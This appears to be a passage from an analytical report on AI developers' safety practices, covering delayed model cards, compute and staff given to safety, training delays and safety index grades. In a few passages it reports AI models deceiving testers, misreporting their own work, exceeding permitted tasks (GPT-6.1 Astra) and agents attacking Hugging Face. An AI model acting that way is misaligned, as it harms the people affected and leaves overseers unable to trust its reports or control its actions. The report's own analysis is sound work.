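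Google later filled much of the gap with a longer report, published in late June. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives 27 June as the date of the updated card. But in August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted a fixed timetable for future reports and the names of outside testers. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, it had not answered the same question about government testers.

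xAI was slower with Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Users had meanwhile found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, as described by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

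xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared about six weeks after the launch and covered malicious use and loss of control. It supplied the missing document, but a card written after a launch may include tests that the developer ran after the launch too. It is therefore weaker evidence of what managers knew when they approved the model.

The same thing happened with Grok 4.5 a year later, though the delay was much shorter. Forkast, a trade publication, criticised xAI for launching it without a model card or any safety results. The company, now trading as SpaceXAI, published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) five days after the launch. It reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards. Unless the card notes otherwise, the results come from the version that customers use, which is better than testing an earlier version and assuming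 that nothing changed.

A late model card suggests that the developer cared more about the launch date than the publication date, because it released the model without waiting for the card. Lateness doesn't prove that testing was short, since Google may have tested Gemini thoroughly and been slow to write up the results. Bankston concluded that companies that can't keep their basic transparency promises are releasing models too quickly.

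### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI imposed unusually tight controls and delayed full access for developers. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, nevertheless accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required. The group claimed this broke California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025.

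The dispute is over what the Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework requires the extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk only when the model can also operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and said the model had gone through its full testing and approval process. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Even if OpenAI had always intended this reading, outsiders learned about it only at the launch.

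The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a wider pattern in which companies tend to set aside commitments that conflict with a launch. This supports the idea that pressure to ship weakens safety work. However, the group looks for violations, so it is more likely to record a broken promise than a launch that a developer quietly postponed. The disagreement over GPT-5.3-Codex also concerns the safeguards that followed the tests, a different complaint from the one about testing time.

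California's law also has gaps. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside its disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and later asked for stronger security requirements throughout a model's development. Documents published at a model's release do little about dangers like this one, because the model caused the harm while OpenAI was still testing it.

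### Models that developers held back in 2026

Developers also restricted or withheld several important models in 2026. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its cybersecurity capabilities. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help owners repair them or criminals exploit them. Giving defenders access first lets them make repairs before attackers have the same tool.

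Google gave a similar reason when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. At first Argon went mainly to vetted cybersecurity specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, and Google also gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use the early testers' feedback to improve its safeguards and gave no date for a wider release. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* compares this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview.

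The restriction lasted about two weeks. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers (Gulf News, *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses*, 2026). Free users still had no access (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*), but charging for a model is not a safety measure. Google also offered hundreds more Fairwind partners a version without the usual limits on cybersecurity work. On the day of the wider release, it published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This was faster than the three-week wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, although a blog post is not necessarily a substitute for a card.

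Google had good commercial reasons to hurry. It had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June, and was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after a change of leadership at Google DeepMind, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Restricting Argon for two weeks was therefore a real precaution, though Google gave up fairly little by doing it. The value of the restriction would depend largely on whether the early testers led Google to change anything.

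In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

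NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Astra had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI still let poor results on deception stop the launch, as it had promised after the GPT-4o episode, in which it had concentrated on users' approval of the model. It plans to train the underlying model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

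The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI commercially. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. Competition clearly doesn't always make a lab release a weak model. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had already paused some training. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. Business customers would also have disliked a coding agent that misreported its own work, so OpenAI's commercial interests partly favoured waiting.

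### Deadlines or too many products

Most of these cases concern a single flagship model, and the clearest complaints are about speed. The Financial Times' sources described short deadlines, and Bankston blamed a "competitive rush" for the missing reports. Either could happen at a developer with only one business. The decisions to hold back Mythos Preview, Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra don't show the effect of breadth either, since the stated reasons concerned each model's abilities or behaviour.

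OpenAI in April 2025 is the best place to look for overstretched testers. That month it released GPT-4.1, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and the update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The Financial Times report came out the same month. If the same people worked on all four releases, each one left them less time for the others. But all four were general-purpose models for OpenAI's main business, so any strain would have come from frequent releases of similar models rather than from side projects.

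Google's records contain a similar hint. It updated the cards for two Gemini 2.0 models on 10 and 15 April 2025, then published the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. A small team may have been working through a backlog, or the company may have been responding to bad publicity from Nolan and Kahn's article, which appeared on 9 April.

For testers, the number of releases may matter more than the number of businesses. If Larch's testers have 48 working weeks a year and handle one model at a time, four releases leave 12 weeks for each, and 24 releases leave two. The result is the same whether Larch releases 24 versions of its chat assistant or 12 versions each of an assistant and a video app. But testers can reuse most of their checks on a new version of the assistant, while a video app needs new checks for problems such as faked footage of real people.

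OpenAI's policy of red teaming risky new kinds of product reflects this difference, and Google lists separate model cards for its music and video models. Approval may be harder to expand than testing. A developer can hire another red team for its video app, but if one committee judges the safeguards for every release, each new product takes up some of its members' attention.

None of the cases shows this happening. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many days each tester spent on each release, and whether a launch elsewhere in the company pulled any of them off the work. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes the tests in detail but includes neither.

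## Papers, staff and compute given to safety

AI developers rarely publish how much of their staff and compute goes to safety. Outsiders can count a company's research papers, but for those figures they mostly depend on what managers announce and what employees tell reporters.

### Counting published papers

The largest count comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about models that produce text, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, but the researchers also took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. They used a language model to pick out papers on safety and reliability, which they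 defined as research that identifies or reduces harm from AI or makes models more dependable. It found 1,178, about one in eight.

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The table gives the adjusted figures for all generative AI research, including safety.

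| Company | Papers | Citations per paper | All citations, to the nearest hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 | 8,100 |
| Google DeepMind, with the rest of Google | 969 | 72 | 69,500 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 | 12,600 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 | 12,000 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 | 17,700 |

Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic and OpenAI received more citations for theirs. Citations measure influence better than effort, and one famous paper can change a company's total. The data omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. Meta's figures are probably too low as well, because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website.

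The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities produced a growing share of the research on bias. Only 4% of company papers, compared with 6% of university papers, dealt with uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and no paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

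Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of this gap. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers or attract lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily do the research because they lack the company's records of how people use the product. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought focused on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. They argue that this school treats the model itself as the source of danger and so draws attention away from how people use it.

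Their figures give the commercial explanation some support. Overall, the universities published about 2.3 papers for every company paper. The two groups were nearly level on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, with 28 university papers and 24 company papers. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies eight. Customers quickly notice code that doesn't work, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. But the numbers are small, and universities have other reasons to study certain subjects. Many have medical schools, for example, which could explain why they published 53 papers on medical uses and the companies only nine.

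These results don't fit neatly with the prediction that rewarding product work draws effort away from alignment more than from filters. The companies published plenty on alignment, while only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. Companies probably build filters without writing papers about them, partly because a detailed description could help people bypass the filters. A count of papers therefore misses much of the safety work that grows as a company adds products.

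The number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, and they link the decline to its shift from pure research towards the Gemini product. If a developer does the same safety research but publishes less of it, other companies can learn less from it, but the amount of safety work hasn't fallen.

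The study ends in March 2025, before most of OpenAI's new ventures, so it can't show how those ventures affected its research. Google and Microsoft, the broadest companies in the study, published the most papers, but they are also much larger than OpenAI and Anthropic were. Their output at least shows that a broad company can sustain a large research programme.

### Why shares of papers mislead

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by Finke, is a smaller count that follows each company over time. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had a Gemini model judge from the titles alone whether each was about safety. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work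 around 2023.

That conclusion is uncertain. Finke himself called the link between his measure and companies' real priorities dubious, and the uncertainty ranges for his estimates of the three companies overlapped or nearly did. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. If Anthropic moved more of its posts there over time, its safety share would appear to fall even if its safety research was growing. Finke accepted the criticism and said he would probably need to make a second version. He had also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have started publishing more.

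Another commenter objected to the comparison with Google DeepMind because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini, which makes safety a smaller share of its total. All three labs also keep most of their work on improving language models secret, while many labs still publish safety research that has commercial value.

Leaving other research unpublished raises safety's share of a developer's papers, while publishing papers from new ventures lowers it. Suppose Larch, a hypothetical developer, completes 20 safety projects and 80 projects to improve its models in a year. It publishes all the safety projects but only 20 of the others, so safety makes up half of its papers but a fifth of its research. Larch then opens a biology laboratory that publishes 40 papers. Safety's share of its papers drops to a quarter, although the amount of safety work hasn't changed. If Larch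 later stops publishing its work on improving models, the share rises to a third, again with no change in safety work.

A new scientific venture will almost always lower safety's share of papers in a count like Finke's, so such counts are a poor test of whether breadth harms safety research. The venture's papers are also evidence that breadth helps long-term research. Larch's biology laboratory has added 40 pieces of research, some of which may take decades to become useful.

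### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Compute is harder to count than papers, but it gives a better idea of what a company's managers are willing to spend. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. People often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much larger commitment for a company that keeps buying chips. OpenAI also did not specify in the announcement whether the team would get that amount every year or use it up gradually by 2027.

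In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike also said that month that his team had been struggling for compute. The team closed less than a year into the four-year period, so OpenAI could in theory have intended to provide most of the compute later, but that would not explain why it refused requests from a team to which it had publicly promised compute.

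Unlike most safety commitments, OpenAI's promise was public and included a number. Outsiders still couldn't check it, because OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured or how much the team used. They learned that something was wrong only through a leak from people close to the team.

More than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training to safety. This figure can't be compared with the percentage OpenAI had promised, so it doesn't show that the company delivered between a quarter and half of its promise.

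One reason is that the two percentages are shares of different totals. Suppose Larch had 100,000 processors in 2023 and promised 20% of them, or 20,000, to alignment. If it has a million by 2026 and moves 5% to safety, that is 50,000 processors, two and a half times what it promised. If its total had only doubled, 5% would be 10,000, or half of what it promised. OpenAI's compute grew a great deal between the two dates, but without the totals, nobody outside the company can say which example is closer to what happened.

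The 2023 figure was also a total share of compute, while Chen was describing an increase. If safety already used 3% of OpenAI's compute, moving another 5% would bring it to 8%, and if it used 15%, the new share would be 20%. The 2023 promise was for research on controlling AI far more capable than people, whereas Chen was speaking about safety in general, which can include monitoring a company's own agents. Monitoring may take a lot of compute because other models have to read what the agents write. OpenAI could greatly increase it without giving alignment researchers any more processors.

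Chen's statement is still useful because he named training as the source of safety's compute. He made it after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reports of the Sora app's closure link its processors to OpenAI's main products. If both accounts are right, training the next model competed with safety for compute more than the video app did, at least by late summer 2026. Chen runs both research and safety, though, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed his figure.

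### Anthropic's transfers of staff

In August 2026, Anthropic also transferred about 150 engineers from its products to security, reliability and privacy. This is the most direct evidence from any frontier developer that product work and some kinds of safety work draw on the same people, since an engineer who can build a feature for Claude can also repair a weakness in Anthropic's systems. In the multitask model, this means that *k*, the interference between tasks, was above zero.

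Only part of this is safety work. Protecting models from theft clearly is, but reliability work usually means keeping a service running, which customers want whether or not the model behaves well. None of the three areas is alignment research, which product engineers may not be trained to do.

Anthropic took its next group of safety staff from different teams. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for new laws to slow AI development and announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, which runs finished models. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

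This time Anthropic took people mainly from building and running models. Researchers who design rewards for reinforcement learning know how a model learns to cheat, so they are probably more useful to an alignment team than engineers who design a website. If so, alignment teams compete for staff mainly with the company's own work on more capable models, as they would at a developer with one product.

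The transfers are large for a safety team but small for the company. Mint's and Hindustan Times' figures imply revenue of roughly $35 billion in the year to September, which at Mint's figure of $6.6 million per employee would mean Anthropic had about 5,300 people. If "dozens" means 50, the August and November transfers total about 300 people, or 6% of the company. They would make up a larger share of technical staff. The size of Anthropic's safety teams before the transfers is also missing and matters more, since another 150 people could double a team or barely change it.

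Labs also announce when staff move to safety work but seldom when they move back. A researcher who spends a month on safeguards and then returns to pre-training contributes much less to safety than one who stays for three years.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research would continue during the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if the improvements were still inadequate in January.

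Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it. The same report cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay postpones about as much progress as Anthropic made in 12 weeks the year before.

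Anthropic added a smaller restriction. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time, once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This effectively gives them a two-week head start without requiring extra processors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

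Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. The company also decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. But Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company mentioned the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

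### Can product income pay for safety?

The delay tests the argument that profitable products help safety by letting a lab afford to wait. Anthropic could afford six weeks. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, before it raised more on the stock market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $1.4 billion, so even if all those processors had stood idle, which they didn't, the delay would have cost around 1% of Anthropic's money.

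The real cost may have been much lower. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it can supply, so processors it doesn't need for pre-training in December could serve paying customers, if it can switch them over. A short delay at this stage might bring in extra revenue at first. The loss would come later, when the new model reached customers after a rival's.

Holding back a finished model is a more expensive precaution. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, affecting some newer models until the filters against misuse improve, and notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic had already paid to train any model it was holding back, and each week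 of waiting cost it sales.

Most of Anthropic's $131 billion came from investors. The company had raised $141 billion in all, and it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, only between April and June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Product income still mattered, because investors would probably not have given so much money to a company without customers. It was also covering more of the costs. Compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026).

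This supports the argument that commercial success can fund caution, but it doesn't show that a company needs many ventures to be commercially successful. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from Claude. A developer with one very successful product may be able to afford a longer delay than one with ten unprofitable products.

Anthropic can easily afford a six-week delay, but it might not be able to afford a year's delay because of its computing commitments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annual revenue at the rate of spring 2026. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the processors. It needs fast-growing sales to pay for these contracts, and it gets those sales mainly by releasing better models.

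Money can't remove the competitive disadvantage of safety work. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Extra revenue can pay for more testers and processors, but some tests still take time, and a company racing its competitors has little time to spare.

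Amodei offers another reason why commercial success could help safety. He thinks a leading company can persuade others to copy its safety practices, because they compete for the same recruits. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. By this reasoning, a delay can hurt safety as well as sales, since a company that falls behind loses some of its influence. That gives Anthropic a safety argument for hurrying, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it is acting out of caution or ambition.

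Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei's essay appeared, which suggests that investors didn't expect the six-week delay to do serious damage. But Tech Trenches notes that the company was joining major share indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved.

### Acting before or after an incident

A company that can afford precautions may still wait for something to go wrong before taking them. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay in pre-training. The prospectus supports part of this. It shows that Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October and was concerned about theft of the model's weights, and no such theft is publicly known.

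Anthropic decided on the delay before any known theft, but after a summer of warnings about how capable models could be at breaking into computers. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents involving its own models. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry.

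The August transfer of product engineers and OpenAI's move of compute away from training both came only a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. That timing suggests both companies were responding to events, although each transfer may have had more than one cause.

Anthropic's best claim to have acted early is its handling of Mythos. Tech Trenches recounts a post in which Amodei said that the company had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Most of that period came before that summer's incidents. The estimate of the lost lead comes from Amodei, as does the claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances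 have at times forced its decisions.

OpenAI could less easily afford to take precautions early, since it was losing far more money than Anthropic in 2026. But lack of money doesn't explain why its executives rejected a request for better monitoring because it would have delayed model releases. The monitoring would have cost little compared with OpenAI's quarterly losses.

### What Anthropic's accounts leave out

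Tom's Hardware lists three main costs in Anthropic's stock market prospectus: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not one of them, although a prospectus is usually the most detailed account of its finances that a company publishes. Safety spending is probably spread across these categories, with alignment research under research and development and some of the safety filters under the cost of serving customers.

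The accounts also don't show how much of the research compute goes to safety. Anthropic told investors that all its work draws on one pool of compute, but Tom's Hardware notes that the company didn't explain how it divides the pool. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors. In his essays, Amodei has the opposite incentive, to overstate the company's commitment to safety.

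According to the published totals, compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Safety compute would have had to grow just as fast to keep its share. A safety team whose compute tripled over that year would have lost about 40% of its share.

### Disclosures that would settle the shares

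AI labs could answer most of these questions by publishing a table of their compute by purpose every quarter. The table would separate pre-training, reinforcement learning, alignment research, tests before release, monitoring and serving customers, and give amounts as well as percentages. With such a table, anyone could have checked OpenAI's 20% promise within months.

The definition of safety work would matter as much as the numbers, because some training makes a model both safer and more useful. Suppose Larch spends 10% of its compute on research that only helps safety, 20% on training its assistant to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and 70% on everything else. It could truthfully report a safety share of 10% or 30%. Anthropic's plan to improve the data and reinforcement learning tasks it uses in training is hard to classify for the same reason. Reporting work with both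 purposes separately would be more honest than counting it entirely as one or the other.

Staff figures should show how many people work on each kind of safety, which teams they came from and how long they stay. A record of what safety teams requested and received would be even more informative. If they asked for 1,000 processors and got 300, it should also show which project used the other 700. A list of unpublished research by subject would correct for the work that paper counts miss.

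Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, since detailed training figures would help their competitors. Strauss and colleagues propose different levels of access to records of how people use AI products, which companies also keep secret. Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under a duty of confidentiality, and regulators could demand the rest. The same arrangement could work for figures on compute and staff. An auditor could also record the planned date of a training run in advance, which would answer Tech Trenches' complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can verify its delay.

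Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, which could let them see most of these figures. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Evaluators could still learn a lot from less access if they saw how a company allocated compute before and after it launched or closed a venture. If Larch opened its video app in March, that spring's records would show whether the app's processors came from safety, from training or from a new delivery of chips.

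## Broad and narrow developers compared

Developers don't publish how they divide their compute, but outside organisations have graded most of them on what they do disclose. If breadth weakens safety work, narrow developers should earn better grades than broad ones that are otherwise similar. This is a rough test, because there are few frontier developers and they differ in many ways besides breadth.

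### How two organisations grade developers

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, compared whole companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using system cards, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

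SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework omits it, and 100% if the company carries out the measure exceptionally well.

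The two ratings overlap because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when grading frameworks, though its own reviewers decide the grades. Agreement between the ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

| Developer | Breadth | Institute's grade, July 2026 | Institute's score, December 2025 | SaferAI's score, July 2025 |
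|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrow | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | 35% |
| OpenAI | Broad, with cuts from March 2026 | C (2.28) | 2.31 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a very broad company | C (2.01) | 2.08 | 20% |
| Meta | Very broad | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | 22% |
| xAI | Few AI products; part of SpaceX since February 2026 | F (0.65) | 1.17 | 18% |
| Safe Superintelligence | No products | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

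The institute's scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

### What the grades suggest about breadth

Anthropic comes first on both ratings, as the claim about breadth would predict. But six or seven companies are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and these ratings cover only five of the six in the table. The result also depends heavily on how one classifies xAI. If the order from narrowest to broadest is Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Google, its rank correlation with the July 2026 grades is 0.3, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If xAI counts as part of SpaceX and goes between Meta and Google, the correlation rises to 0.7. Even then, about 12% of random orders would fit the grades at least as well.

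The institute's scores for the other four companies give the claim little support. Z.ai, a Chinese start-up that concentrates on AI models, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to one of China's largest online retailers and operates under the same national laws, scored 0.87. DeepSeek, another narrow Chinese developer, scored 0.47. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33, although its business is far narrower than Google's or Meta's. These scores also have problems, since only Z.ai of the four answered the survey. Mistral told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models that anyone can download and change, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

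Changes in developers' scores since the Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) don't follow breadth closely either. OpenAI began cutting projects in March 2026, but its score hardly moved. Meta's score rose by 0.22 while the company remained very broad. xAI's score fell by 0.52 in the months when it joined SpaceX, which fits better with the claim that breadth weakens safety work. However, this was also the first time xAI had not answered the survey, and reviewers criticised it because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of others, including children. That scandal began before SpaceX took over. The institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so small changes in score mean little.

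The domain grades are more useful than the totals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got C+ for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, though the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. For existential safety, which includes alignment research, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+ and Google DeepMind got D. Anthropic had its largest lead in governance and accountability, where it got B, OpenAI got C and Google DeepMind got C−. That domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers, which a developer could improve without closing any products.

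Breadth can also lower a company's grade without reducing its safety work. A company with more consumer products has more ways to harm people, and the index counts those harms. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Anthropic runs no social network, so it can't lose marks for harm caused by one.

Both ratings reward companies that publish a lot, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. But leaving out its grades for information sharing does not change the order of the five developers in the table. A practical test gave similar results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports that safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood attempts to bypass them far better than those on Google's and xAI's.

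The institute also has political aims. It gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The evidence behind its grades predates the attack on Hugging Face and the training delays of autumn 2026, so the grades don't reflect some of the year's worst failures and strongest precautions.

### Anthropic's narrow business

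Anthropic's focus on text and code for businesses and programmers has probably spared its safety staff some work. They don't have to detect faked videos of real people, for example.

Anthropic faces commercial pressure despite its narrow focus. Its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop buying at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity, but you may*. The newspaper puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $500 billion, and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion. Anthropic has no unrelated business to help pay for them.

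Anthropic's income depends on how its latest models compare with its rivals'. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow by the company's standards. He links the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If that reading is right, Anthropic's focus has tied its business more closely to the race for more capable models.

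### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Other developers followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks. They range from the coding start-up Magic to Amazon and Microsoft, so breadth evidently doesn't determine whether a company writes one.

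Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic would now consider a pause, but its decision would depend on how far ahead of its competitors it was. In exchange, it promised to disclose more, including regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan for improving its safeguards.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to study the most capable models. It also argued that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements by itself, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state, and that governments had done less to regulate AI than it had hoped. None of these reasons involves the number of products Anthropic sells.

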